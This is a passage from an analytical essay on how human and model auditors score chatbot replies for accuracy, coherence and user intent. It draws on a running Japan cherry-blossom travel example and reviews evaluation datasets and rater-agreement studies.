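| Hosking and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| *OpeNLGauge* | No | No | Yes | No |

"Unclear at first" means that Wang and colleagues had to clarify for their raters, during the project, whether earlier turns counted. "Partly" is generous because both rubrics mention logical flow or progression, but an argument can be easy to follow and still be wrong. None of the four has a separate item for whether the reasons support the conclusion.

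Some prompts for model judges exclude valid reasoning from coherence. The prompt in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives the top coherence score to a reply that shows understanding of the question and contains no hallucinations, but tells the judge not to consider whether the answer is "correct or logical". An invented fact could therefore lower the score, while a fallacy should not. *Model vs. User* (2026) combines grammar, vocabulary and internal consistency in a single score, and *HumaniBench* (2025) adds unclear pronouns to a similar mixture. Separate scores can still overlap. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) lists coherence, which includes "logical consistency", beside consistency, which means avoiding contradictions, so one contradiction could lower a chatbot's score on both.

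### Valid reasoning and true premises

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Validity does not require the premises to be true. Suppose a chatbot tells the traveller: "Cherry trees all over Japan blossom in June. Kyoto is in Japan, so its cherry trees blossom in June." The argument is valid but its first premise is false, so it should pass on coherence and fail on accuracy.

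The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a real example of this. A user asked for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. The reply described eczema as a sign of a tainted body and soul, and recommended better hygiene and spiritual guidance. The guidelines give it 0 out of 4 for correctness and 3 for coherence. The coherence score is defensible, though it seems unfair to the user, because the advice follows from the false diagnosis and the correctness score already reflects the error.

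The opposite case, in which the statements are true but the reasoning is bad, is harder to catch. Suppose the chatbot replies, "Tokyo's blossom is over by mid-May. Kyoto is smaller than Tokyo, so its blossom is over by then too." Every statement is true, including the conclusion, but a city's size has no bearing on when its trees flower. An auditor who splits the reply into atomic claims will score it at 100%, and one who looks for contradictions will find none. The reply doesn't mislead the traveller about Kyoto, but the same reasoning could do so about smaller towns in the far north, where the trees flower weeks later.

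As with other implied claims, an auditor could write down the link, such as "Kyoto's blossom ends by mid-May because the city is smaller than Tokyo", and mark it false. The error would then appear in the accuracy score.

Strict validity is too high a standard for most advice. "Most of the blossom will be over, so plan your days around gardens" is sensible but not strictly valid, because the traveller might prefer to look for a late-flowering tree. A fairer test is whether the reasons, if true, would give good grounds for the conclusion. That is a matter of degree, so two careful auditors may disagree about whether a reply passes.

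Everyday reasoning also leaves premises out. "You arrive on 15 May, so you will miss the blossom in Kyoto" is invalid as written, because it leaves out when Kyoto's trees flower. Nearly all replies have gaps like this, so rather than fail them all, an auditor has to supply the missing premises, which takes knowledge of the world. If the chatbot instead writes, "You arrive on 15 May, so you will be in time for the blossom in Kyoto," the step works only with the false premise that the blossom lasts until then. The reply has an accuracy error if the auditor supplies that premise, but a coherence error if the auditor judges only the words on the page.

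### What counts as a contradiction

Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. Mentioning something new is therefore not a contradiction, though a language model can treat it as one. *TWIST* (2026), a proposed test of conversational memory, used a model to write draft messages that contradict what the recipient had said earlier. The model often wrote drafts about something the recipient had never mentioned, such as a podcast. It also attributed one speaker's words to the other. *TWIST* therefore required an exact quotation of the contradicted words for each supposed contradiction. After this and other checks, only 200 of about 490 items of all kinds remained. Human auditors could similarly quote both statements whenever they report a contradiction.

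Quoting the chatbot is not enough to settle subtler cases. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations for testing model judges, includes contradictions made by changing a qualifier. For example, a chatbot first calls something the "primary factor" and several turns later "one of several factors". Both descriptions could be true, since a primary factor can be one of several. They conflict in emphasis, so an auditor has to decide whether the change would lead a user to believe something different.

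Other contradictions appear only when a third statement is added to the first two. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, call these conditional contradictions. In their example, the Smith family always takes tropical vacations in winter, and the Smiths enjoy skiing every winter. Both can be true until a third statement adds that the family takes only one vacation a year. Even then, to find a contradiction, a reader has to assume that the Smiths don't live beside a ski slope, where they could ski without taking a vacation.

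In the Japan reply, for example, the festivals and the closing warning conflict only given the user's fixed dates. An auditor who sees the reply without the conversation may reasonably find it coherent. Under a rubric that scores only organisation, the reply would do well even if the auditor saw the conversation.

An auditor who has read the whole conversation may still miss a contradiction that depends on facts about the world. For example, *I like fish, especially dolphins*, the title of a paper on contradictions in dialogue by Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), sounds wrong only to someone who knows that dolphins are mammals.

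### When a chatbot corrects itself

Consistency with earlier turns is not always desirable. Suppose a chatbot tells the traveller that a festival starts on 25 April, and two turns later writes, "I gave you the wrong date. It starts on 20 April." *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), which introduced the ABC-Eval method of labelling chatbot behaviour, defines self-contradiction as contradicting something the bot said earlier in the dialogue. Read literally, that definition counts the correction as a self-contradiction, so a chatbot that repeated the wrong date would get a better consistency score than one that corrected it.

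A sensible rule is not to count a change as a contradiction if the chatbot openly acknowledges it. The wrong date is still an accuracy error in the turn where it appeared, but the user now knows which date to use. If the chatbot switches to 20 April without comment, the auditor should record a contradiction even though the new date is right, because the user has two dates and no way to choose between them.

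A correction can be inaccurate even when the chatbot openly acknowledges it. If a user wrongly insists on 1 May and the chatbot apologises and agrees, the reply is consistent under the rule but false. The conversations that *RankJudge* generates avoid these complications because the earlier turn is always accurate and the later one always contains the flaw. In a real conversation, an auditor who finds two conflicting statements still has to find out which, if either, is true.

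### Early tests: DECODE and ABC-Eval

Nie and colleagues built DECODE, a dataset for testing whether software can find contradictions in conversations. Crowd workers wrote new endings for existing dialogues in which a speaker contradicted an earlier statement, producing 17,713 dialogues. For the test sets, the researchers kept only examples that three other workers all judged contradictory, which left 4,121. This rule made the labels reliable but removed the debatable cases that auditors find hardest to judge.

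The researchers then trained small language models to detect contradictions. Their preferred design compared the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and took the highest probability of contradiction among those pairs. It was right on 93% of the written dialogues and 85% of a set of conversations between people and chatbots. In both sets, half the dialogues ended in a contradiction.

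Contradictions are much rarer in full conversations than in a balanced test. When the researchers ran the detector on whole chatbot conversations, only 381 of 8,933 messages were contradictory. The detector caught 74% of these, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictory, so it found about 280 contradictions and raised about 900 false alarms. Accuracy on a balanced test can therefore be a poor guide to how much checking an auditor will have to do.

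Another design took the whole dialogue as a single input. It was right on 97% of the written dialogues, better than the pairwise detector. The researchers then deleted the lines that each ending had contradicted, so that no contradiction remained. The whole-dialogue design was right on only 34% of these altered dialogues, against 78% for the pairwise one. It had apparently learned what contradictory endings tend to sound like, without comparing them with the earlier lines. The pairwise design doesn't use the other speaker's messages, so it could not find a conflict that depends on the user's travel dates.

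ABC-Eval measured how often contradictions occurred without anyone writing them on purpose. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging 30 messages each. Trained workers marked every chatbot message for specific behaviours, including contradicting itself, contradicting or misremembering what the user had said, and repeating information needlessly. These faults appeared in about 5% of messages. If they fell at random, roughly half of all conversations with 15 chatbot messages would contain at least one. Students tended to give lower quality ratings to conversations with consistency faults.

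### What people and newer models miss

Those four chatbots are long obsolete, but later experiments show that contradictions remain difficult to find. Gokul and colleagues gave two expert annotators 140 examples, all meant to contain a contradiction, and asked whether each one did. In 100 of the examples, two statements conflicted, either within one document or between two. The annotators found 84 of these, and the researchers rechecked the other 16 and judged them contradictory too. The other 40 examples were conditional contradictions, of which the annotators found only 17.

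The second result may exaggerate the difficulty. A language model wrote the examples, and one conditional contradiction printed in the paper contains no conflict. Its first two documents are identical and about an artist, and the third is about someone devoted to a single pursuit. If other examples had the same defect, some of the 23 apparent misses were correct answers. The 16 misses among simpler contradictions are firmer evidence, because they came from experts who were looking only for contradictions.

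Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested faulty reasoning more directly. They had a model write step-by-step reasoning ending in a verdict for 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a text. They left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to remove an important premise or step, introduce a contradiction, or add an invented detail. Each of 800 online participants read one version and said whether it contained "a factual or logical error".

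| Version | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.5% |
| Premise or step removed | 39.4% |
| Contradiction introduced | 69.0% |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to notice. Removing a step raised the share of readers who reported an error by only about 24 percentage points, from the 15.5% who reported one when there was none. Participants did not have to identify the error, so some who answered yes may have objected to something else. But they were untrained members of the public who each saw one item, and an auditor with a checklist might do better.

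Park and colleagues gave models the same task, and the models also did worst on missing steps. When the researchers examined unedited reasoning from six models, missing steps were the most frequent error. So, at least in reasoning about pictures and moral questions, the error that readers are least likely to notice is also the most common.

Park and colleagues also had two annotators check the edited reasoning before the experiment. The annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases and rated overall coherence as preserved in 97.5%. Since the edited texts included deliberate contradictions, "coherence" here must have meant something closer to smooth reading than to logical consistency. Annotators using the word this way could give reasoning a high coherence score even when they knew it was flawed.

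Length also makes consistency harder to check, because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of claims. Checking 20 claims for accuracy takes 20 checks, but comparing them with one another takes 190 comparisons for every pair and 1,140 for every group of three. For 100 claims, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. No human auditor compares them all. Auditors rely on remembering that they read something different earlier, which works better for a date in the previous paragraph than for a qualifier 40 turns back.

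Software can check a reply against more of the conversation, if the audit's designer supplies it. *VISTA* (2025) presents a method for checking conversations claim by claim and tests it on 500 dialogues, half of which include a chatbot reply that contradicts an earlier turn. With GPT-5 as the checker, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from about 25 out of 100 without the full dialogue to 86 with it. GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 89, when it judged the dialogue directly without the claim-by-claim procedure. Newer models are probably better at this, but no model can detect a conflict with a turn that is missing from its input.

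Software that checks for contradictions can raise false alarms even within a single document. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a much older model, flagged about 79% of documents with a planted self-contradiction but also about 30% of those without one.

### When nearly every reply gets a high score

A criterion helps compare chatbots only if their scores on it differ. Clear writing stopped meeting that condition early, as even chatbots from a 2017 competition usually wrote understandable sentences. In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) used two yes-or-no questions in place of a coherence rating for those chatbots. Annotators judged 80% of replies comprehensible but only 45% on topic.

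By 2024, coherence scores in the HelpSteer2 dataset were close to the maximum. The mean was 3.64 out of 4, up from 3.30 in the previous version, and Wang and colleagues concluded that coherence was "no longer a challenge for the stronger models". The correlation between coherence and overall helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while that between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Coherence scores varied too little to account for much of the variation in helpfulness, and some of the variation they did have was noise, because raters agreed less about coherence than about correctness.

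The conclusion holds for the mix of qualities that the raters scored, which gives much of its weight to readable prose, but it does not establish that the replies were well reasoned. Most of the replies came from language models, which can reproduce the form of an argument, including words like "therefore", whether or not the reasons support its conclusion. In the Aveiro study, Oliveira and colleagues found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, but a fallacious reply can also be long, formal and full of citations.

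An average score can also hide large differences in how often chatbots contradict themselves. Suppose a reply with a contradiction scores 2 on the HelpSteer2 scale and every other reply scores 4. A chatbot that contradicts itself in 2% of replies averages 3.96, and one that does so in 6% averages 3.88. The second makes the error three times as often, but its average is only 0.08 lower. Publishing the percentage of replies with a contradiction would show the difference, and HelpSteer2 already has a checkbox that could be used to calculate it.

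It has no checkbox for a conclusion that does not follow. An auditor checking the reply about Kyoto's size would find no repetition, change of style or contradiction to tick. The reply is short and clear, and all its claims are true, so it could earn full marks for both coherence and correctness.

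## User intent: what was asked, what was meant and what was needed

A reply can be accurate and coherent without being useful to the person who asked. Rubrics tend to cover usefulness with a single question, such as whether the reply addresses the user's intent. But "intent" can refer to the words of the request, the goal behind it, what the user would choose with better information, or what would be good for them. Often one reply satisfies all four, so the auditor doesn't notice the ambiguity. When a reply satisfies only some of them, careful auditors can answer the same question in opposite ways.

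### Four layers of intent

Gabriel (2020) drew these distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophy paper on what AI systems ought to follow. The paper does not discuss audits, but four of the options it compares describe what an auditor might look for in a reply. Gabriel calls the middle two "expressed intentions" and "informed preferences".

| Layer | What the auditor asks | In the Japan conversation |
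|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Did the reply do what the words asked? | A plan for a trip in mid-May |
| Purpose | Did it help with what the user was trying to do? | Seeing cherry blossom |
| Considered preference | Would the user still choose it if informed and thinking clearly? | Perhaps a trip to the far north, or one planned around gardens |
| Interest | Is it good for the user? | An enjoyable holiday, with no money wasted on festivals that have ended |

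The instruction is in the text, so auditors can usually agree on what was asked, but following it literally can ruin the result. Gabriel's examples are King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, and a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

To judge purpose, the auditor has to work out what the user's words imply, which takes some knowledge of how people live and talk. A purpose can also rest on a mistake, as it does if the traveller believes Kyoto's cherry trees flower in May. Considered preference, meaning what the user would want if better informed, removes the mistake, but nobody can observe it, so the auditor has to imagine that user and may imagine someone much like the auditor. Even fully informed people can want things that are bad for them.

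Judging a reply by the user's interest avoids that problem. Gabriel argues that people disagree less about the things that make a life go well, such as health, security, relationships and autonomy, than about what it is rational to want. However, a reply that serves the user's interest can still wrong somebody else, for instance by helping the user steal. An audit can cover such replies with a separate safety criterion, as Google's researchers did in the scheme that Oliveira and colleagues consulted.

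### Google's Needs Met scale

Google has a detailed rubric for intent, written for search results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had about 16,000 contract raters in 2023. Raters now use the 2025 edition of Google's *General Guidelines*, which is 182 pages long. They see a query, the searcher's language and region, and a result, and they rate the result on a five-level scale called Needs Met.

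| Rating | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The query clearly seeks one specific result, and this is it |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for a reasonable reading of the query |
| Moderately Meets | Helpful for a reasonable reading |
| Slightly Meets | Less helpful for a reasonable reading, or helpful for an unlikely one |
| Fails to Meet | Useless to all or almost all users |

Raters judge each interpretation of a query by how many people are likely to mean it. Most people who search for "hot dog" want the food. A good page about an obscure 1984 film called *Hot Dog* can earn a rating of Slightly Meets, while a page about an overheated dog would fail.

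The highest rating available depends on the query. A result for "What country is Mount Fuji in" can earn the top rating, Fully Meets, but no result for "knitting" can, because some people want patterns and others want videos. Two search engines, or two chatbots rated the same way, could therefore get different average scores only because one received more questions with a single answer.

Google defines intent as what the user is trying to accomplish, which is the purpose layer, but its detailed rules also cover the other layers. Raters must pay attention to important words in the query, so an emergency number does not serve someone who searched for a county's non-emergency number. Informational results must be accurate to earn a Highly Meets rating, and medical ones must reflect established consensus unless the user is clearly looking for another view. Combining these requirements makes sense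 for a search company that wants one score for helpfulness. In an audit with separate criteria, a low score under these rules could mean either that the answer was false or that it was true but answered the wrong question.

The Japan reply would do badly on this scale. A result that misses a key aspect of the query cannot earn even Slightly Meets, and mid-May is a key aspect. Even if a lenient rater gave the reply credit for mentioning the date in its last sentence, the guidelines also limit a result with a very misleading title to Slightly Meets, because the page disappoints people who click on it. The reply disappoints its reader in much the same way, since it opens with three festivals and admits only at the end that the blossom will be over.

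Needs Met raters also represent everyone in a region who might type the query, whereas a chatbot audit considers one user, here a traveller who has already given the dates. Google's example of a middling result for "how much does a camel cost", searched from Las Vegas, is an overview that leaves out what someone there might want to know, such as the local purchase price or the cost of upkeep. Unlike a search result, which has to cover the likely readings, a chatbot can ask which one the user means.

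The two kinds of system are becoming more alike. The 2025 edition of Google's rater guidelines added examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written answers shown with search results. According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025), Google said that its rating guidance had not changed. Raters therefore use the same scale for links to web pages and for text written by a model.

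### Four hard cases

Suppose four auditors each score only one layer. The traveller's requests below are invented, and a chatbot could plausibly give each reply.

| Request and reply | Instruction | Purpose | Considered preference | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What should I take for a ten-hour flight?" The chatbot gives a packing list. | Pass | Pass only if the user meant luggage | Unclear: the user might rather have been asked | Pass |
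| "Where in Kyoto is the blossom best in mid-May?" The chatbot explains that it will be over and suggests towns in the far north. | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Plan me a restful week with a new city every day." The chatbot plans a week in two cities without comment. | Fail | Pass | Unclear | Pass, with a reservation |
| "Actually, we'd like to go hiking." The chatbot drops the blossom and plans hikes. | Pass | Pass only if hiking replaces the blossom | Depends on why the user changed their mind | Pass |

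The question about the flight is ambiguous, because people take both luggage and medicine. If the traveller has just written that they never sleep on planes, they probably mean medicine, and the packing list doesn't serve their purpose. If the conversation doesn't show which they mean, a reply that asks serves their purpose better than a guess, though an auditor who scores only the instruction would mark it as no answer. Covering both readings may be better still if it adds only a sentence. The interest auditor has little concern about the packing list, because a wrong guess does little harm. Recommending a sedative would need more care, since the chatbot doesn't know what else the traveller takes.

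The question about Kyoto assumes something false. The accuracy check covers whether the blossom really will be over. For intent, the auditor has to decide whether correcting a question serves the person who asked it. Google's guidelines treat such a correction as helpful. For a search about an old rumour that mixing Mentos and Coca-Cola can kill, they give a Highly Meets rating to a page that calls the story false and explains why.

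Correcting a user's mistake may not be enough. If a chatbot tells a traveller only that Kyoto's blossom will be over, the traveller still has no plan. A rater judging user intent should prefer a reply that also suggests somewhere else to see blossom. Other questions, such as why Australia moved its capital to Sydney, need no further answer after the correction. A rubric that always requires an alternative would reward padding in replies to those questions.

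In the third case, the request defeats its own purpose, because changing cities every day is tiring. A chatbot that simply obeys makes Midas's mistake. But replacing the plan without telling the traveller is also a fault, even for the interest auditor, since Gabriel counts autonomy among the things that make a life go well, and the traveller may find trains restful. A better reply, which all four auditors could accept, would give the seven-city plan, say how much of the week it leaves for rest, and offer the slower version.

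When a user changes their mind during a conversation, a workable rule is to score each reply against what the user had written by then, and the whole conversation against the goal the user ended with. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, a study of technical support chats, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) used something like the second part of this rule. If an experienced helper proposed a different solution, the annotators measured success by progress towards the new goal.

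This rule can hide a failure. Suppose the traveller turned to hiking because the chatbot had wrongly said that no cherry tree in Japan flowers after April. The hiking plan then serves a goal that came from the chatbot's own error, but an auditor who sees only the last exchange would give the plan full marks.

### How much of the conversation the auditor sees

An auditor who was not the user has to infer intent from the text of the conversation, and the scores depend on how much of that text the evaluation's designer shows. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested this in *Context Does Matter*, using 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowd workers judged the same recommendations after seeing none, part or all of the earlier conversation. Three workers rated each recommendation for relevance (whether the film matched the stated request), and three rated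 its usefulness to that user.

The relevance and usefulness ratings correspond roughly to different layers of user intent. A film can be relevant because it is in the right genre but useless to someone who dislikes its main actor. To help them judge usefulness, the workers who rated it also saw the user's next message.

The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

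| Conversation shown | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| None, plus the user's first stated wish | 0.75 | 0.71 |

More context helped the workers agree about relevance. Without it, they rated more recommendations as relevant, apparently because they had no evidence to the contrary. If an audit shows raters only single exchanges, their ratings of the chatbot may therefore be too high.

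Workers agreed less on usefulness when they saw both the conversation history and the user's next message. Siro and colleagues explain that the two could suggest different ratings. For example, a recommender might repeat a film that the user had already mentioned, and the user might then say they would watch it. Some workers penalised the repetition, while others gave credit for the user's enthusiasm.

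Context also changed the labels. Workers' usefulness labels with no history matched their labels with the full history in only about 15% of cases. Random guessing among three labels would match about a third of the time, so the extra context must have pushed the ratings consistently in one direction. A usefulness score is hard to interpret unless the audit reports what the raters saw.

The last row of the table shows that workers who read a single earlier message agreed with each other more than those who read everything. But agreement does not make a label right, and users in these conversations tended to keep the same preference throughout, unlike the traveller to Japan, who switched to mid-May after their first message. Auditors who saw only that message could agree almost perfectly that three blossom festivals were an excellent suggestion, and they would be wrong because the dates had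 changed.

Siro and colleagues acknowledge that the study has no ratings from the people seeking films. It therefore shows when outside raters agree with one another, but not when they agree with the user. An audit could test that only by collecting ratings from both groups for the same replies.

### Evidence from later turns

Users often reveal in a later message that an earlier reply missed the point. Sarkar and colleagues looked for such moments in 200 chats in which people helped others with the Ubuntu operating system. They annotated "friction", a disruption caused by one person wrongly assuming that the other shares some knowledge. In one chat, a helper assumed that the user knew the command for changing folders, and the mistake became clear when the user asked what to type. An auditor who judged only the helper's earlier message would have had no reason to mark it down.

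Three computer science students also scored whether each person had achieved their goal. Friction occurred in 53% of the successful chats and 64% of those that made no progress. The gap is modest, and some chats without friction also failed, so a lack of friction is weak evidence that a user was satisfied. Success was also hard to judge from outside. The students' chance-corrected agreement was 0.58, even though the goal was as concrete as repairing a computer.

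Some of the difficulties users have with a chatbot leave almost no trace in the text. In one chat, a user read the word "try" as part of a command, and only an error message several turns later exposed the misunderstanding. GPT-4o explained that case incorrectly, though it did better when users openly expressed confusion. Newer models can probably infer more, but if the conversation stops, the user may have been pleased or may have given up.

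An audit can also avoid the guesswork by giving raters a description of the user. For *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote profiles of invented users, including their occupation, personality and habits. Nine evaluators chose which of two replies was more helpful and better suited to the person described. The team discarded pairs on which the evaluators agreed poorly, so the test contains few of the disputes that make intent hard to judge.

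Even after that filtering, some of the remaining choices were hard. The best models of the time picked the evaluators' choice about 90% of the time when one reply was clearly less personal, but only about 70% of the time on the hardest pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. A profile also describes a type of person, not what someone wanted from a particular conversation. A chatbot audit with real users could ask each user, before they see the reply, to write a sentence about what they want.

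### "Did they answer?"

Raters can disagree about intent even when they all read the same text and know the setting well. In *Did they answer?*, Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test label 1,000 questions and responses from 20 hearings of the US Congress. The workers first labelled whether the witness answered, shifted to a different question or claimed to be unable to answer, and then labelled why. A shift, for instance, could be an honest correction of the question or an attempt to dodge it.

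The workers disagreed on 53.5% of the responses, even though the researchers ignored any label that only one worker had chosen. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.65 on what the witness did and 0.38 on why. Workers sometimes quoted the same words to support opposite labels. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, offered to clarify what had happened, one worker read it as a correction and another as a tangent.

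Workers' dislike of a witness explained only part of this. Their feelings towards the witness correlated weakly with the labels they chose, and sometimes all of them, including those who liked the witness, read a response as evasive.

The 53.5% figure is not an estimate of how often auditors will disagree about chatbots. The researchers wanted disagreement, and chose long hearings because these were likely to be argumentative. The witnesses faced hostile questioning and had reasons to be evasive. Most importantly, the workers judged the motives of the person answering, while a chatbot auditor tries to work out what the person asking wanted.

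The second most common dispute, over whether an answer was a correction or a dodge, does carry over to chatbot replies that challenge the question. If a user asks which painkiller is safest with alcohol and the chatbot replies that the safest choice is not to combine them, one auditor may see a false presupposition corrected and another may see the question avoided. The higher agreement on what witnesses did suggests that auditors could judge what a reply does instead of guessing at a motive. A rubric could have them check, for example, whether the reply names the assumption it rejects and gives the user some way forward.

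### The dispute over user satisfaction

Because inferring intent is so uncertain, there is a case for letting users decide. They know things that an auditor can't find in the text, and their ratings cost little to collect. There is also a moral argument for trusting them, because an auditor who marks down a reply that its user liked may be imposing personal tastes on a stranger. This is more likely when the auditor judges by the user's considered preference or interest, since both require deciding what the user ought to want.

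The first objection to relying on satisfaction is that it can miss whether a reply helped the user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that people can click on a link without benefiting from it, and that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". The traveller's preferences could easily be misinformed. Every evaluator in the Aveiro study rated the Japan reply relevant, so a real traveller might well have been pleased with it before the trip. Adaptive preferences are those people have lowered to match what they expect to get. Gabriel is concerned with people whose hard lives have taught them to ask for little, but a milder version could affect audits, because users who are used to vague answers may give them good ratings.

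Developers often have no ratings, so they infer satisfaction from behaviour. Gabriel calls this approach "revealed preferences" and notes that many goals could explain the same behaviour. A user who sends ten more messages, for example, may be fascinated or still trying to get a straight answer.

Judging a reply by the literal request does not avoid these problems. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that instructions and intentions can be misinformed, irrational or unethical too. Any standard that comes from the user will include some of the user's mistakes, but replacing it with another gives the auditor power over what counts as help.

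Much of the dispute is easier to resolve if auditors separate what users want from what they believe. If the traveller would be happy with gardens, the auditor has no grounds to object. But if the traveller likes the reply because they think the festivals will be on in mid-May, their rating shows that the reply was persuasive, not that it was helpful. An audit could test for this by having users rate a reply before and after they learn what the fact-check found. The second rating would be closer to the user's considered preference than any auditor's guess.

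That procedure takes more work and is possible only while the user can still be reached. It also doesn't resolve conflicts between a user's informed preference and their interest, as when someone asks for a crash diet, learns the risks and still wants it. More evidence about what the user meant wouldn't settle this, so the rubric has to state which layer takes priority.

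## Whether the three criteria can be judged separately

An audit that reports three scores treats them as three pieces of information. If a chatbot's accuracy score rises after an update while its coherence score stays level, the developer will conclude that the new version gets more facts right and reasons no better than before. That conclusion is safe only if a change in one quality leaves the scores for the others alone. The case for believing this has three premises:

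1. Each criterion has its own frame of reference, so auditors compare the reply with something different each time.
2. A reply can fail any one criterion and pass the other two.
3. Auditors can attend to one criterion at a time.

Even if the three criteria are defined distinctly, their scores won't be separate measurements if raters can't keep the criteria apart when they apply them.

### Replies that fail on one criterion

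Replies that fail on only one criterion are easy to write. For example, the traveller to Japan might ask whether Kyoto will still have blossom in mid-May.

| Reply | Accuracy | Coherence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, but trees flower later in the far north. Kyoto became the capital in 1894." | Fail (it was 794) | Pass | Pass |
| "No, because Kyoto is smaller than Tokyo. Trees flower later in the far north." | Pass | Fail | Pass |
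| "Kyoto has many temples, and cherry trees grow beside some of them." | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The first reply meets the intent criterion only because its false claim doesn't affect the trip. If the chatbot had given the wrong month for the blossom in the far north, the reply would have failed that criterion too.

Research on models' written reasoning includes cases where text meets one criterion but fails another. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) notes that reasoning on hard science questions can be coherent but rest on an invented fact. It also describes text from a small model, Phi-4-Reasoning, that scored 5 for factuality but 2 or less for usefulness, because every claim came from the problem but the reasoning had broken down into repetition. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) compared seven models on four datasets and found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the soundness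 of the reasoning and the correctness of the answers, though 28 data points are weak evidence.

Even if the three scores nearly always agree in an ordinary sample, a criterion can be worth scoring separately for the few replies on which it disagrees with the others. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria for AI-written consulting work rose and fell together, yet each criterion still added information to some decisions about whether to accept the work.

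### How facts and intent depend on each other

The claim that each criterion has its own frame of reference is harder to defend. Auditors compare facts with the world, but which facts matter depends on the user. The year a temple opened is a detail to a traveller and may be the whole point to a historian, so an auditor who weights errors by importance has to work out the user's intent first. An auditor who checks implied claims has to do this too. In the Japan reply, the mention of festivals implies something false only because the traveller specified mid-May.

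Judging intent requires factual knowledge as much as judging accuracy does. An auditor can't judge whether a plan will let the traveller see blossom without knowing when the trees flower. An auditor who believes that festivals run until June would pass the Japan reply on both accuracy and intent, so one mistake would produce two wrong scores. Judging coherence also requires factual knowledge whenever the auditor has to supply a missing premise.

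A defender of separate scores can reply that two criteria remain distinct even if judging one requires information about the other. A doctor has to know a patient's height to judge whether the patient's weight is healthy, but height and weight are still separate measurements. Auditors can likewise record the user's purpose and conditions, then check the facts, and then give the results to the intent auditor, who only has to judge whether the reply serves that purpose given those facts.

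This defence supports reporting three scores side by side, but not adding them up. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that a weighted total assumes each criterion contributes independently, whereas some criteria are prerequisites for others. If a chatbot recommends a festival that doesn't exist and gives clear directions to it, the total will include credit for the directions.

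### One flaw, three deductions

The Japan reply's main flaw is that it includes three blossom festivals in a plan for mid-May. Suppose three auditors each score one criterion from 0 to 4 and deduct 2 points for a serious flaw. All three can justify a deduction for the festivals, so the reply could get 6 out of 12. A reply whose only flaw was equally serious but fell under a single criterion would get 10.

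*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) calls this "double-penalization" and tries to prevent it by requiring each rubric item to cover one aspect of a reply. That rule removes near-duplicate items, but it doesn't help with the Japan reply, because each of the three auditors applied a distinct criterion correctly. A better remedy is to record the flaw once, with the words that cause it and the criteria it affects, so that the audit can report one flaw with three effects.

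Records like these also reveal which criteria overlap, and in which direction. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, examined a scheme for sorting sentences in commercial documents by the kind of benefit they offer a buyer. The experts who designed the scheme wanted one category per sentence, but nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. To locate the overlaps, the researchers calculated, for each pair of criteria A and B,

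overlap from A to B = items with both A and B / items with A.

In a hypothetical audit of 200 replies, 40 contain accuracy errors, 80 fail to meet the user's intent, and 36 do both. So 90% of the replies with accuracy errors also fail on intent, but only 45% of the replies that fail on intent contain accuracy errors. Without the accuracy criterion, the audit would miss 4 faulty replies, and without the intent criterion it would miss 44. The correlation between the two labels is 0.51 in both directions, so it doesn't show this difference.

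### The mismatched-reply test

The overlaps described so far would occur even if auditors made no mistakes. Hosking and colleagues tested whether people can attend to one criterion at a time. Their crowd workers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models, for errors such as irrelevance, false claims and self-contradiction. Workers saw the texts in pairs under a prompt, and in some pairs one text answered a different prompt. For example, directions for making sloe gin might appear under a request to summarise a news article.

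Pairing a text with the wrong prompt makes it irrelevant but leaves its wording unchanged, so reports of irrelevance should rise while reports of false claims and self-contradictions stay the same. The instructions asked workers to judge each error separately where possible, and said that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality and contradiction. They also told workers to look facts up.

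| Error | Should the wrong prompt matter? | Did workers report it more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | Yes | Yes |
| Misrepresenting the request | Yes | Yes |
| False claims | No | Yes |
| Self-contradiction | No | Yes |
| Repetition | No | No |

Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a first impression of the text and let it influence their answers about individual errors. This is the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgements of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists it among the classic, well-documented errors people make when marking essays.

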